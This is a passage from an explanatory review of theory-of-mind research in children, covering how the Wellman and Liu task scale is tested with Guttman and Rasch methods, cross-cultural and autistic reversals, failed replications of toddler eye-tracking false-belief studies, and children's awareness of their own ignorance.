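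The pass rates give the same answer. Green's method mainly counts cases in which a child fails one task and passes the next harder one. If knowledge access and false belief were unrelated, 27 per cent of children would fail the first and 59 per cent of those would pass the second, so 16 per cent of all children would show this pattern. Adding the expected errors for all four neighbouring pairs, with a small correction for larger reversals, gives about 0.46 errors per child in five answers, or a reproducibility of .908.

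The 80 per cent figure should also be compared with a baseline. With these pass rates, about 58 per cent of children would fit one of the six patterns even if the tasks were unrelated. The real children clearly fitted more often than that, but only by about 22 percentage points.

Even a good consistency score doesn't show that the tasks measure a single ability. Children get better at almost everything between three and six, so tests of hopping, tying shoelaces and reading might also form a Guttman scale in a sample with that age range. Some children might also pass more tasks because their language is better. In *The Mind Behind the Message*, Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter (2012) used an extended version of the scale to study how scores related to age and language ability in typically developing children. Scores rose with age when they held language ability constant (a correlation of .37),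 and with language ability when they held age constant (.33). So language doesn't fully explain why older children score higher, though memory and attention also improve with age and might explain some of the rest.

### The Rasch model

A Guttman scale leaves no room for luck or lapses. A child who understands ignorance perfectly well but is looking out of the window when the question comes will break the pattern. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, allows for this by predicting how likely a child is to pass:

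P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The Rasch model puts a child's ability and a task's difficulty on the same scale. A child whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of passing it. If knowledge access has a difficulty of 0 and false belief a difficulty of 1, a child with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of passing the first and a 50 per cent chance of passing the second. The chance of failing the easier task and passing the harder one is .27 × .50, or about 13 per cent. A Guttman analysis would count that pattern as an error, but under the Rasch model some children should show it.

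The model allows individual children to depart from the order, but the order of difficulty must be the same for every child. This is because a child's chance of passing a task depends only on the difference between the child's ability and the task's difficulty. A fixed order of difficulty is part of measurement invariance, the property that a test measures the same thing in the same way in different groups.

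Unlike a Guttman scale, the Rasch model also estimates how far apart the tasks are, so it can show that two "steps" are really one. *The Validity and Scalability of the Theory-of-Mind Scale with Toddlers and Preschoolers* (Hiller, Weber and Young, 2014) set false belief at 5.0 on its scale and found hidden emotion only 0.12 harder, which is less than half the uncertainty in either estimate.

### Guessing and task format

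One task can be harder than another for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, such as longer sentences or more questions. Wellman and Liu tried to limit this by using similar stories, materials and kinds of question throughout, but they couldn't make every task equally easy to pass by guessing.

In the diverse-desires and diverse-beliefs tasks, the child chooses between two options, so a child who guesses passes half the time. In the knowledge-access and false-belief tasks, the child must also say correctly whether the character has looked inside the container, so a child who guesses at both questions passes only a quarter of the time. Guessing does not explain why diverse desires was easier than diverse beliefs, or why knowledge access was easier than false belief, because the two tasks in each pair have the same number of questions.

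Guessing may well explain much of the gap in pass rates between diverse beliefs (84 per cent) and knowledge access (73 per cent). If every child who lacked the relevant understanding guessed at random, these rates would mean that about 68 per cent of the children understood diverse beliefs and 64 per cent understood knowledge access. The gap would shrink from 11 points to 4, which is very little in a sample of 75. This correction is rough, since young children often give a consistent wrong answer instead of guessing. On the knowledge-access task, for instance, both correct answers are "no", so a child who says yes to everything will always fail.

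The hidden-emotion task had a different fault. Children chose between a happy, a neutral and a sad face, but Peterson and colleagues mention pilot work in which children and adults often called the neutral face "angry". A child who pointed to it might have meant that the boy was hiding his feelings or that he was showing them. The researchers added a question about why the boy tried to look that way. This made the answers clearer, but it also required the child to explain something, which no other task on the original scale did.

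### The same children over time

Wellman, Fuxi Fang and Candida Peterson later tested the same children repeatedly to see whether each one passed the tasks in the order that single-session studies had suggested. *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development* (Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues, 2011) reports that children in the United States, Australia and China generally followed the order already found in their own country.

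The original evidence came from single sessions, which can show that few children pass a harder task without passing the easier ones. A single session can't show that children who pass only the easier tasks will later pass the harder ones, or that they will keep the abilities they already have. Testing the same children repeatedly checks both assumptions. It can't show which of two abilities came first if a child acquires both between visits, so it works best when visits are close together or the tasks are far apart in difficulty.

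### China and Iran

In *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* (2006), Wellman, Fang and colleagues compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 in the United States and Australia. The Beijing children passed about as many tasks at the same age, but they found knowledge access easier than diverse beliefs, the reverse of the Western order for those two tasks.

Two features of the Beijing study might have produced this result without any difference in how the children thought about minds. Few of the children were familiar with pets, so the researchers replaced the missing cat with a coat, which one person thought was in a cupboard and another thought was under the bed. The coat version might be harder, since coats don't move by themselves and people don't usually keep them under beds. Because of China's one-child policy, most of the children also had no siblings, so they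 may have had fewer chances to hear another child disagree with them.

Shahaeian and colleagues checked both possibilities by testing 58 children in Shiraz, Iran, and 77 in Brisbane, Australia. They used the original pet story in both countries, and nearly half of the Iranian children had siblings. The Iranian children still found knowledge access easier than diverse beliefs, while the Australians showed the usual order. Children with siblings progressed faster in Australia, but having a sibling was not related to the order in either country.

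The researchers had predicted this result from differences in upbringing. They argue that many parents in Iran and China encourage children to respect their elders, avoid arguments and acquire knowledge, while many Australian and American parents encourage them to voice their own opinions. Children may first think about minds in terms of what their families talk about most, whether that is who knows something or who disagrees. The researchers' evidence about parents comes from other studies, so they haven't shown that children whose own parents discourage argument are the ones who reverse the order.

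Guessing can't explain the difference between countries either, because children in Shiraz and Brisbane answered the same questions. But it could have influenced which order appeared in the West, where the two tasks may be close in difficulty. *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children*, a Swedish study of deaf children who use sign language, found no difference between the two tasks in the share of children who passed.

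Because of this reversal, the same score can mean different things in different countries. An Australian child who scores 2 has most likely passed diverse desires and diverse beliefs, but an Iranian child who scores 2 has most likely passed diverse desires and knowledge access. Anyone who applied the Australian order to the Iranian child would misjudge what that child understands. As with the mirror and trolley tests in Scotland and Zambia, researchers have to check the order in each group before they use a single score to compare the groups.

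These two tasks could change places because understanding that two people disagree doesn't require understanding that someone is ignorant, or the reverse. False belief is more closely tied to knowledge access, since a boy who wrongly thinks a box contains plasters also doesn't know what is in it. If Brainerd's argument about "measurement sequences" applies anywhere on this scale, it applies to the step from knowledge access to false belief, which neither the Chinese nor the Iranian children reversed.

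### Deaf and autistic children

Deaf children with hearing parents often learn to sign late, so they miss years of conversation about what people think and want. Peterson and colleagues tested 31 of them, along with 44 autistic children, 41 with a diagnosis of Asperger syndrome and 68 typically developing children. They used the five tasks plus one about sarcasm, in which rain ruins a picnic and a girl says, "It's a lovely day for a picnic."

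The deaf children, who were nine and a half on average, passed 3.2 of the original five tasks, the same as hearing preschoolers with an average age of four and three-quarters. Despite this delay, 29 of the 31 deaf children fitted the usual order, with a consistency of .75. Earlier work by the same group had found that deaf children who sign from birth because their parents are deaf progress as fast as hearing children. So lack of conversation, more than deafness itself, seems to cause the delay. *Theory-of-Mind Development in Young Deaf Children With Early Hearing Provisions* also supports this explanation. It studied 84 deaf and hard-of-hearing children aged three to six, most of them learning to speak, and found that the length of their experience with hearing affected their scores.

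These results show that the pace of development can vary widely while the order stays the same. Age is unlikely to explain the order, because most of the children were far older than the preschoolers for whom Wellman and Liu designed the scale. But the evidence for the sarcasm step is weak, because only one deaf child passed the sarcasm task, and a task that almost everyone fails will fit at the top of any scale.

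Among typically developing children, there is better support for placing the sarcasm task after hidden emotion. Of the 19 who passed only one of the two tasks, 17 passed hidden emotion. Of the whole group, 87 per cent fitted the six-task order, with a consistency of .76. Many of the older children had passed all the easy tasks, which could have inflated the fit, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the four hardest, and consistency rose to .89. But among the 16 children aged six to seven and a half, half passed hidden emotion and half passed sarcasm, so the difference in difficulty may vary with age.

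In a 2005 study, Peterson, Wellman and Liu found that autistic children tended to pass hidden emotion before false belief, the reverse of the usual order. The later study found the same reversal in a new group of autistic children, with 52 per cent passing hidden emotion and 43 per cent passing false belief. Eighty per cent of the autistic children fitted the reversed order, and consistency was .67.

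Nine autistic children passed hidden emotion but failed false belief, compared with only one typically developing child and none of the deaf children. This is good evidence that the usual order doesn't hold for autistic children, but weaker evidence that they follow the opposite order. The pass rates imply that five autistic children passed false belief but failed hidden emotion, and a split at least as uneven as nine to five would arise by chance about 40 per cent of the time. The reversal is credible, at least on average, because the two studies agree, but individual autistic children may go either way. Among the children with Asperger syndrome, 63 per cent passed each task.

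Autistic children may be able to pass the hidden-emotion task without understanding what other people believe. The researchers accepted answers such as "so they don't tease more", which a child could give after learning a rule about not letting bullies see that you are upset. If so, the task would measure a different ability in children who rely on such a rule, and this would change the order of difficulty.

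### Younger children, older children and the order of testing

Hiller and colleagues gave the scale to 68 Australian children aged two to five, 19 of them under three. Some children passed the diverse-desires and diverse-beliefs tasks soon after their second birthday, so researchers can use at least the easier part of the scale with toddlers. Scores correlated at .67 with a separate false-belief task, although the wide range of ages must explain some of that correlation.

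Of the children, 72 per cent fitted one of the six patterns. Reproducibility was .93, above the usual threshold, but Green's formula gives about .88 even for unrelated tasks. Consistency was only .41, below its usual threshold, and rose to .60 when the hidden-emotion task was dropped. All five tasks fitted the Rasch model, and only one child's answers fitted it poorly, though with 68 children this kind of check can miss fairly large problems.

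The problem was that false belief and hidden emotion were almost equally hard. None of the youngest children passed either task, so their results couldn't show which was harder. Hiller and colleagues concluded from a further analysis that these toddlers weren't the cause of the problem. However, the analysis they describe allowed the effect of age to vary between children, when the question was whether it varied between tasks.

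They also gave every child the tasks in the same order, from easiest to hardest, which can affect the results. *Skalierung von “Theory of Mind“-Aufgaben*, a 2006 validation of the German translation with 107 children aged three to five, confirmed the scale but found that children performed better, and fit the scale better, when the tasks got steadily harder than when the order was arbitrary. Wellman and Liu had found no such effect. Perhaps early success gives children confidence, or the easy tasks teach them what kind of question to expect. Either way, a good fit can come partly from how the tester orders the tasks, and studies that use different orders aren't strictly comparable.

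A single scale is harder to defend for older children. *Scaling of Advanced Theory‐of‐Mind Tasks* (2016) covers three studies of 82, 466 and 402 schoolchildren aged eight to ten. The tasks, which included beliefs about other people's beliefs, recognising emotions and taking another person's perspective, didn't fit one scale. The results separated into three groups, or factors: reasoning about social situations, reasoning about ambiguous information, and noticing when someone breaks a social norm. The tasks within each of the first two groups formed a developmental progression, but those about social norms did not.

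Peterson and colleagues extended the scale upwards with only one task, which they wrote to resemble the hidden-emotion task as closely as possible. With a wider range of tasks, a child can be ahead in one kind of reasoning and behind in another, and a single total score doesn't show this difference.

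## Eye-movement tests of false belief in toddlers

Every task on Wellman and Liu's scale requires the child to answer a question, so a child who understands false beliefs but struggles with questions will score too low. Since 2005, researchers have tried to avoid this problem by recording where toddlers look. The first results suggested that children understand false beliefs by about their second birthday, roughly two years before they can answer questions about them. Most attempts to repeat these results have failed, and it is unclear whether the gaze tests measure an understanding of belief.

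### From spoken answers to gaze

The evidence from spoken answers is solid. In 2001, Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled 178 studies of explicit false-belief tasks. Young three-year-olds did worse than chance because they tended to say that the character would look where the object really was. Performance rose with age, and older preschoolers did better than chance. Children improved earlier in some countries than in others, and some versions of the task were easier, but performance rose with age everywhere.

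*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1994 study by Wendy Clements and Josef Perner that gave an early sign that children's gaze might reflect another's false belief before their spoken answers do. In the study's story, Sam, a mouse, can leave his home by either of two exits, each with a box in front of it. He thinks his cheese is in box A, but the children know that it is now in box B. When they heard that Sam was coming to get his cheese, most young three-year-olds looked at exit A. When the experimenter asked them where he would come out, they said exit B. The gaze of children under three showed no sign that they took Sam's belief into account.

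In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported a much earlier success, in infants of 15 months. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In the study, an adult saw a toy go into one place, and it then moved while she wasn't watching. The infants looked longer when she reached for its real location than when she reached for where she should have thought it was. Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds could also predict what a mistaken person would do, because most looked at the right spot before the person moved. The two studies seemed to lower the age at which children understand false beliefs from about four years to two or less.

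### One anticipatory-looking trial

Southgate and colleagues' test measures anticipatory looking, which is gaze towards the place where a person is about to act. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in detail in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. The toddler sits on a parent's lap and watches a video while an eye tracker records their gaze. In the video, a woman sits behind a panel that has two windows, with a closed box under each.

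The video begins with two practice trials. A bear puppet puts a ball in the left-hand box and leaves. The windows light up and a sound plays for a second. Just under two seconds later, the woman reaches through the left-hand window, opens the box and takes the ball. The second practice trial is the same, except that the ball goes in the right-hand box. A toddler who has understood what the woman wants should now look at the right-hand window before she reaches. The researchers analyse only the toddlers who look there, since the others have given no sign of predicting her reach.

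In the test trial, the woman gets distracted by a ringing sound and turns away. What she misses depends on the condition:

- **Moved in sight.** She sees the bear put the ball in the left-hand box and then move it to the right-hand one. While she is turned away, the bear takes the ball out and leaves with it. She should think that it is still on the right.
- **Moved unseen.** She sees the bear put the ball in the left-hand box. While she is turned away, the bear moves it to the right-hand box and then leaves with it. She should think that it is still on the left.

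She turns back, the windows light up and the video freezes. The main measure is which side the toddler looks at first. The ball is gone in both conditions, so its real location can't attract the toddler's gaze. But when the ball moves while the woman is watching, the correct side is also where the toddler last saw it, so a toddler who ignores her and looks there will pass. When the ball moves while she is turned away, a toddler who does this will look at the wrong window, so this condition is the better test of whether toddlers follow beliefs.

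### Attempts to repeat the result

Southgate and colleagues tested 36 toddlers and analysed 20. Kampis and colleagues, who included Southgate and Csibra, tested 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest. They registered their analyses in advance and used the original videos, changing only the ringing phone to a bell, since toddlers in 2019 might not recognise the old ringtone. They excluded 70 toddlers, mostly for not paying attention. Of the other 90, 49 looked at the correct side in the second practice trial, barely more than half. In the test trial, 22 of these 49 looked first at the side where the woman should have expected the ball, no better than guessing.

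Two other groups had already reported failures with the same test or a close copy. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018), in *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind*, showed the original videos to two-year-olds in Hamburg. Schuwerk and colleagues made new videos for children aged 21 to 41 months in Salzburg and used only the moved-unseen condition.

| Place and year of publication | Tested | Analysed | Correct, moved in sight | Correct, moved unseen |
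|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen and Budapest, 2021 | 160 | 49 | 15 of 31 | 7 of 18 |
| Hamburg, 2018 (first test trial) | 66 | 30 | 10 of 14 | 2 of 16 |
| Salzburg, 2018 | 48 | 20 | not used | 7 of 20 |

In the moved-unseen condition, only 16 of 54 children across the three studies looked first at the correct side. Random looking would give about 27, so many children probably looked where the ball had last been. A larger and stricter replication by Schuwerk and colleagues, with 78 toddlers aged 25 months, also failed. The same procedure worked with 115 adults, so the videos can reveal belief-based expectations in people who have them and show them in their gaze.

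The weak results in practice trials also cast doubt on the original finding. In the 2007 study, 20 of 31 toddlers passed the second practice trial. If all 31 had looked at random, 20 or more would have passed about 7 per cent of the time. Kampis and colleagues point out that the original study may therefore have selected toddlers who were exploring the screen or reacting to the lights, and that most of these may have looked at the correct window in the test trial by luck.

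Other versions of the test have also produced mixed results. Kaltefleiter and colleagues gave 185 children a gaze test with several trials at the ages of two, three and four. The children scored above chance in one false-belief condition and below chance in another, and they didn't improve with age. Spoken answers improve greatly over the same period, which makes it hard to believe that the gaze test measures an early form of the same ability. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, cites a 2018 overview of 65 published and unpublished studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. Failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes with every method.

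Some implicit tasks replicate, and Lindsey Powell and colleagues suggested a reason in 2018, after some of their replications succeeded and others failed. The tasks that replicate may be those a child can solve just by noticing whether a person knows where something is. A toddler who expects a knowledgeable person to go to the right place, and expects nothing in particular of an ignorant one, will behave differently in the two cases without any idea of a false belief. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access*, tested this by adding a condition in which the person was ignorant rather than mistaken. The 81 children, who were a little over three on average, looked and acted differently when the person's belief was false than when it was true. But they mostly treated a mistaken person like an ignorant one, as Powell's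 explanation predicts.

### Whether the tests agree with each other

A test can replicate and still measure the wrong thing. If toddlers always looked where a ball had last been, every laboratory would find that they passed the moved-in-sight condition, and we would learn nothing about their grasp of belief. So researchers also need convergent validity, meaning agreement between tests meant to measure the same ability. If several implicit tests measure an early understanding of false belief, toddlers who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Results on explicit false-belief tasks do agree in this way.

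Dörrenberg and colleagues checked this by taking four measures from the same 66 two-year-olds. The first was their gaze in the original Southgate videos. The second came from a game in which an adult put two toys in two boxes. Another person then swapped the toys, either in front of the adult or while he was out of the room. The adult pointed to one box and used a made-up name to ask for the toy inside. If he had missed the swap, the toy he meant was now in the other box, but 63 per cent of the toddlers chose the box he pointed to. A similar share, 71 per cent, chose that box when he had seen the swap and it was the correct choice.

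The other two measures were looking time and pupil size, which increases when something catches a person's attention. Toddlers watched new videos in which a woman reached either for the box where she should have thought the ball was or for the other box. They looked longer and their pupils widened more when her reach didn't fit her belief, but only if they saw this ending before the one that did fit. This was the study's best evidence that toddlers take false beliefs into account.

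Looking time and pupil size correlated strongly (.71) among toddlers who saw the unexpected reach first. Some agreement is expected, because both measures came from the same videos and both reflect attention. Agreement between different tasks would have been more informative, but there was almost none for false beliefs. Gaze in the Southgate videos correlated at .18 with success in the toy game, .11 with pupil size and −.25 with looking time.

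These comparisons had only 21 to 24 toddlers each, so only correlations above about .4 would have been statistically significant, and the study could have missed a moderate one. But noise alone doesn't explain why the measures failed to agree, because when the adult's belief was true, toddlers whose pupils widened more at the unexpected reach also did better in the toy game (a correlation of .68, with 22 toddlers). When the belief was false, the correlation was −.04, with 23 toddlers. The researchers tried many comparisons, so the high figure may partly be luck. Diane Poulin-Dubois and Jessica Yott had earlier given 18-month-olds a looking-time test and a helping test. They did not replicate the original finding on either test and found no correlation between the two.

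The lack of correlation between tests therefore matters as much as failed replications. A failed replication removes one test from the evidence, and a better video might restore it. But if different toddlers pass the tests that work, we have no reason to think the tests measure one ability, and no way to decide which of them should set the age of the milestone.

### ManyBabies 2

By 2018 the two sides disagreed about whether the failures came from the toddlers or from the tests. To settle the question, researchers from both sides, including Baillargeon, Southgate, Perner, Poulin-Dubois and Hannes Rakoczy, designed a study together, called ManyBabies 2. It is part of a larger effort to repeat important infant studies in many laboratories at once. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) reported the first results of ManyBabies 2 in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in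 toddlers and adults*, and Zimmer's dissertation contains the full manuscript.

The first step was to make a video that toddlers would follow. In it, a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of the two exits and hides in the box beside it. The bear follows, and while it is out of sight in the tunnel, an eye tracker records which exit the viewer looks at. In a pilot study with 65 toddlers, 68 per cent of first looks went to the exit by the mouse's box, compared with 69 per cent for adults. So toddlers can look ahead to where someone will go to reach a simple goal, at least in this video.

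The main study included 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. It tested the distinction between knowledge and ignorance rather than false belief, because the researchers reasoned that a test that couldn't detect this simpler distinction would have little chance of detecting false beliefs. After four practice trials, each participant saw the mouse hide in one box and then move to the other. The bear watched the mouse move in the knowledge condition, but in the ignorance condition it was behind a door at the back and saw neither hiding place. A viewer who keeps track of what the bear knows should look at the exit by the mouse more in the knowledge condition.

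The study's statistical model estimates that adults spent about 58 per cent of their looking time on the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38 per cent when it didn't. They seem to have expected an ignorant bear to go to the wrong side. Toddlers favoured the mouse's exit in both conditions, but more when the bear was ignorant (about 66 per cent) than when it knew (about 56 per cent). Their first looks showed the same tendency, though the evidence for a difference was weak. The pattern didn't clearly change between 18 and 27 months, and toddlers who had anticipated well in the practice trials showed it too.

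Toddlers therefore responded to the difference between the conditions, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. The researchers came up with several explanations after seeing the data. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults often glanced back at the bear, especially when it was watching. Toddlers mostly kept their eyes on the mouse, so they may not have noticed what the bear could see. They may also have been losing interest in the knowledge condition, because it was much like the four practice trials, during which their anticipation had already declined. Or they may have realised that the bear was lost and looked at the mouse's box because they expected the mouse to give a signal, which would take much more understanding than the other explanations assume.

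If the third explanation is right, adults look towards the mouse's exit because they expect the bear to come out there, while toddlers look there because they expect the mouse to do something. The test would then lack measurement invariance, so researchers couldn't use it to compare the two ages. The data don't directly support this explanation, but the researchers could test it by making the two animals less friendly.

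### Competing explanations

Baillargeon and others argue that infants understand false beliefs but that standard tasks are too demanding to reveal it. To answer a question about Sam's cheese, a child has to understand the question, hold back what they know about the cheese and choose a reply. Scott and colleagues (2012) gave two-and-a-half-year-olds tasks that used speech but didn't require an answer, and the children succeeded, which suggests that answering is harder than following the story. Woo (2022) adds evidence from a method other than gaze, reporting in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* that toddlers judge characters by their intentions even when a false belief about a toy's location keeps a helpful act from working.

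In a 2018 reply to the failed replications, Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Southgate pointed out that many of the studies had changed the procedure and that participants often failed to anticipate even in practice trials. The first point doesn't apply to Kampis and colleagues' study, which followed the original very closely, but their results support the second. They concluded that their result can't show that toddlers lack the ability, because the test didn't get the toddlers to predict anything. The task-demands argument still doesn't easily explain the missing correlations between implicit tasks. Researchers designed these tasks to remove the demands that supposedly hide the ability, so the results should agree better than they do.

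Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for following beliefs. One works early in life and is fast, automatic and limited. The other develops at around four and is slower, more flexible and available for answering questions. This would explain why children can look at one exit and name the other, and why adults might predict others' actions without meaning to. The theory allows implicit and explicit tests to be uncorrelated, but it implies that tests of the early system should correlate with each other. It arose largely to explain the early gaze results, so it loses much of its support if they don't hold up.

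Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) also divide development into two steps. They think toddlers can respond sensibly to a misinformed person they are dealing with directly well before they can judge, as onlookers, what that person thinks. In a recent study that fits this view, 18-month-olds changed how they communicated with an adult who had wrong or incomplete information. One of the researchers, quoted by PsyPost in *18-month-olds tailor communication to others' knowledge, new study finds*, said the results don't suggest that infants can use this understanding to predict what people will do. Dörrenberg and colleagues' toy game is evidence against the view, because toddlers dealt directly with a misinformed adult and still mostly chose the wrong box.

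Sceptics such as Cecilia Heyes think that simpler processes could produce the gaze results. The obvious candidate is a habit of looking where an object last was. Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019), in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, note that most replications had worked only in the moved-in-sight condition, where this habit produces the correct response. They tested 135 adults and 116 children of about five, analysed data from 75 of each, and added a condition in which the woman watched the bear take the ball away. She had no reason to reach for either box, yet both age groups looked longer at the window above the ball's last location.

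That result favours the simple habit, but another result in the same study counts against it. When the ball moved unseen, adults looked longer at the window where the woman should have expected it, which is the opposite of what the habit would produce. The adults in Schuwerk and colleagues' study did the same. The habit may explain what many toddlers do, but it can't fully explain what adults do. Viewers could also pass both conditions without thinking about beliefs, if they had learned that people search for things where they last saw them.

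Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and 13 colleagues titled their 2018 commentary *Do infants understand false beliefs? We don't know yet*, and later results support that conclusion. Southgate and colleagues' test no longer counts as evidence for early understanding, and ManyBabies 2 hasn't provided evidence to replace it. But when toddlers fail to predict a simple reach, or respond unexpectedly to the bear's ignorance, that doesn't show they lack this understanding either.

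### Gaze tests as a lower step on a scale

The gaze test doesn't fit one step below the spoken test on a graded battery, even though children first passed it at two and pass the spoken test at about four. For the battery to form a Guttman scale, everyone who passes the spoken test must also pass the gaze test. Nearly all adults can say where a mistaken person will look, yet 60 of the 135 adults whom Kulke and colleagues tested didn't look at the correct window even in the last practice trial, so many adults would fail the gaze test despite passing the spoken one.

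This happens because nobody asks viewers to predict anything in the gaze test, so the result also depends on whether they feel like predicting and whether their eyes show it. An adult who understands the scene may still look only at the woman's face. Failing the gaze test is therefore weak evidence that a person lacks the ability being tested, and passing is strong evidence that they have it only if no simpler habit would lead to the same look.

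The 1994 mouse study is a better model for comparing the two kinds of measure, because the same children heard the same story and gave both responses. The gap shows that one response came earlier, but not that it reflects a simpler version of the same understanding. To show that, researchers would need to follow children over time and find that those who pass the gaze test early also pass spoken tests early, including tests with a different kind of story. A 2012 longitudinal study by Claudia Thoermer and colleagues found part of this pattern. According to Dörrenberg and colleagues, toddlers' anticipatory looking in a change-of-location task predicted their later spoken answers about changes of location, but not their answers in other false-belief tasks. The link may therefore come from surface similarities between the tasks.

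Until such evidence exists, it is safer to keep implicit and explicit results on separate scales, both for children and for AI models whose internal signals carry information that the models don't report. A combined scale would show a step between looking and answering even if no new understanding had developed.

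## Tests of what children know about their own beliefs and ignorance

In most of the tests so far, children find a mark on their own body or work out what somebody else thinks. They rarely have to say anything about their own minds. To test whether they can, psychologists mainly ask them what they used to believe or whether they know something now.

### A belief the child has just given up

The own-past-belief task is the unexpected-contents task with a question about the child's own earlier belief instead of a friend's belief. After finding birthday candles in a crayon box, the child is asked what they first thought was inside. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington studied this task in 1988, a year after Josef Perner and colleagues used a similar question. Many three-year-olds answer "candles", although they said "crayons" a minute or so earlier. Barreau and Morton (1999) put the share who make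 this mistake at 70 per cent in a version with pencils in a Smarties tube.

In a long dispute about how people know their own minds, the two sides disagree about whether this question is as hard as the usual one about another person. According to simulation theory, people have access to their own mental states and draw on them to understand others, so children should master the question about themselves first. The rival view, called "theory theory", holds that children gradually work out how minds represent the world and apply the same ideas to everyone, so the two questions should be equally hard.

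In early studies, Perner's group found that children answered the question about their own belief more easily than the one about another person's, while Gopnik and Astington found the opposite. Wellman, Cross and Watson pooled the evidence in 2001 and found no significant difference. They argued that simulation theory does not easily explain why children misreport their own beliefs at all.

*Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023) re-examined the difference between children's answers about themselves and about others, using 91 papers and datasets. Three-year-olds did better on the question about themselves, while older children did better on the question about others. A separate set of more than 1,200 children from one laboratory showed the same pattern. The effect is small, since letting the gap between the questions change with age explained only about 1 per cent more of the variation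 in results. The coefficients from the first analysis imply that the crossover occurs at around age five, close to the top of the age range, so that analysis supports the early advantage on the question about themselves better than the later reversal.

Turkish preschoolers show no sign of a reversal. Saçkes, Işıtan and colleagues (2026), in *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding of their own representational change*, gave 493 preschoolers a chocolate box that held crayons. In their first study, 70 per cent were right about their own earlier belief and 31 per cent about someone else's. The question about the self always came first, and for some children the two questions used different verbs. A second study varied the order and matched the wording. The gap narrowed to 69 against 53 per cent but didn't close, even though these children were five on average. Turkish speakers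 have to mark how they came to know something, which may train children to keep track of their own sources, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

Children can also pass without thinking about beliefs. A child who remembers saying "chocolate" can just repeat the word. This may partly explain why children do better on the question about themselves, though it makes the three-year-olds' failures more striking.

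If children had direct access to their own minds, we would expect much more than a modest head start, yet most three-year-olds still get the question wrong. A defender of direct access can reply that the question is about the past, and a person might know exactly what they think now but forget what they thought a minute ago. That reply doesn't work for tests of what children know at present.

### Claiming to know what one can only guess

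Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012), in *Escape From Metaignorance*, asked 92 Austrian children whether they knew which toy was in a box. In one task, the children had no idea what it might be. In the second, the partial-knowledge task, they saw and named two toys before the experimenter hid one of them behind a screen. In the third, they looked inside the box. The right answer was "no" in the first two tasks and "yes" in the third.

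| Age | Correct, no toys shown | Correct, two toys shown and one hidden | Correct, looked inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (youngest just under) | 97% | 22% | 88% |
| 4 | 84% | 31% | 97% |
| 5 | 80% | 35% | 100% |
| 6 | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Children under six could say that they didn't know when they had no idea what was in the box, but after seeing two toys, most claimed to know which one was inside. When the experimenter asked, "Do you really know that or are you just guessing?", only 5 of the 45 children under six who got this question ever admitted to guessing.

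Rohwer and colleagues tested whether children might count a guess between two toys as knowledge because it was fairly likely to be right. They showed another 101 children two, three, five or ten toys. The number of toys made no significant difference, even though a guess among ten will be wrong nine times out of ten. The researchers concluded that young children check only whether a plausible answer comes easily to mind, and mistake that feeling of competence for knowledge. The same feeling could explain the result of a 1994 study by Marjorie Taylor and colleagues, in which 86 per cent of four-year-olds insisted they had long known facts about animals that they had learned minutes before.

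Children judge other people's ignorance better than their own. In two experiments by Beate Sodian and Heinz Wimmer, 35 and 50 per cent of four-year-olds claimed to know which of two balls an experimenter had moved out of sight, but only 25 per cent said that a puppet in the same position would know. Rohwer and colleagues think children use a different rule for other people and judge whether they know something by whether they saw it happen. This rule fails when a person can infer the answer without seeing it. Children who learn that a hidden ball came from a container of blue balls correctly say they know its colour, but those under six deny that another person with the same information knows it.

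These results count against simulation theory, because children who judged others by imagining themselves in their place should make the same mistakes about others as about themselves. The results count less clearly against direct access, because the children may be accurately reporting a real feeling and misunderstanding only what it means.

### Earlier signs of uncertainty

It is odd that five-year-olds overlook their own ignorance, because much younger children seem to act on theirs. Louise Goupil and colleagues found that 20-month-olds turn to a parent for help more often when a memory decision is hard than when it is easy, and that infants search longer for a toy when they have chosen the right place. *Kids as young as two can judge the reliability of their own word knowledge* (Young, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study with similar signs that two-year-olds keep track of which words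 they know.

Some researchers take such behaviour as an early, probably unconscious form of self-monitoring. Others think it reflects a general tendency to avoid risk, since an infant could ask for help because the choice is hard, without registering anything about itself. Risk avoidance is a weaker explanation for persistence after a correct choice if the right and wrong choices were equally difficult. Even if toddlers do monitor themselves, noticing that information is missing is a simpler achievement than realising that a belief might be mistaken. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) point out that studies of toddlers' ignorance give no evidence that the toddlers had formed a belief and then doubted it.

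What a child says about their own knowledge can differ from how they act when informing others. Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, tested three- and four-year-olds who had only partial knowledge of what was in a box. The children overstated their knowledge when an experimenter asked whether they knew the contents, but when they could inform another person, they often declined or gestured uncertainty.

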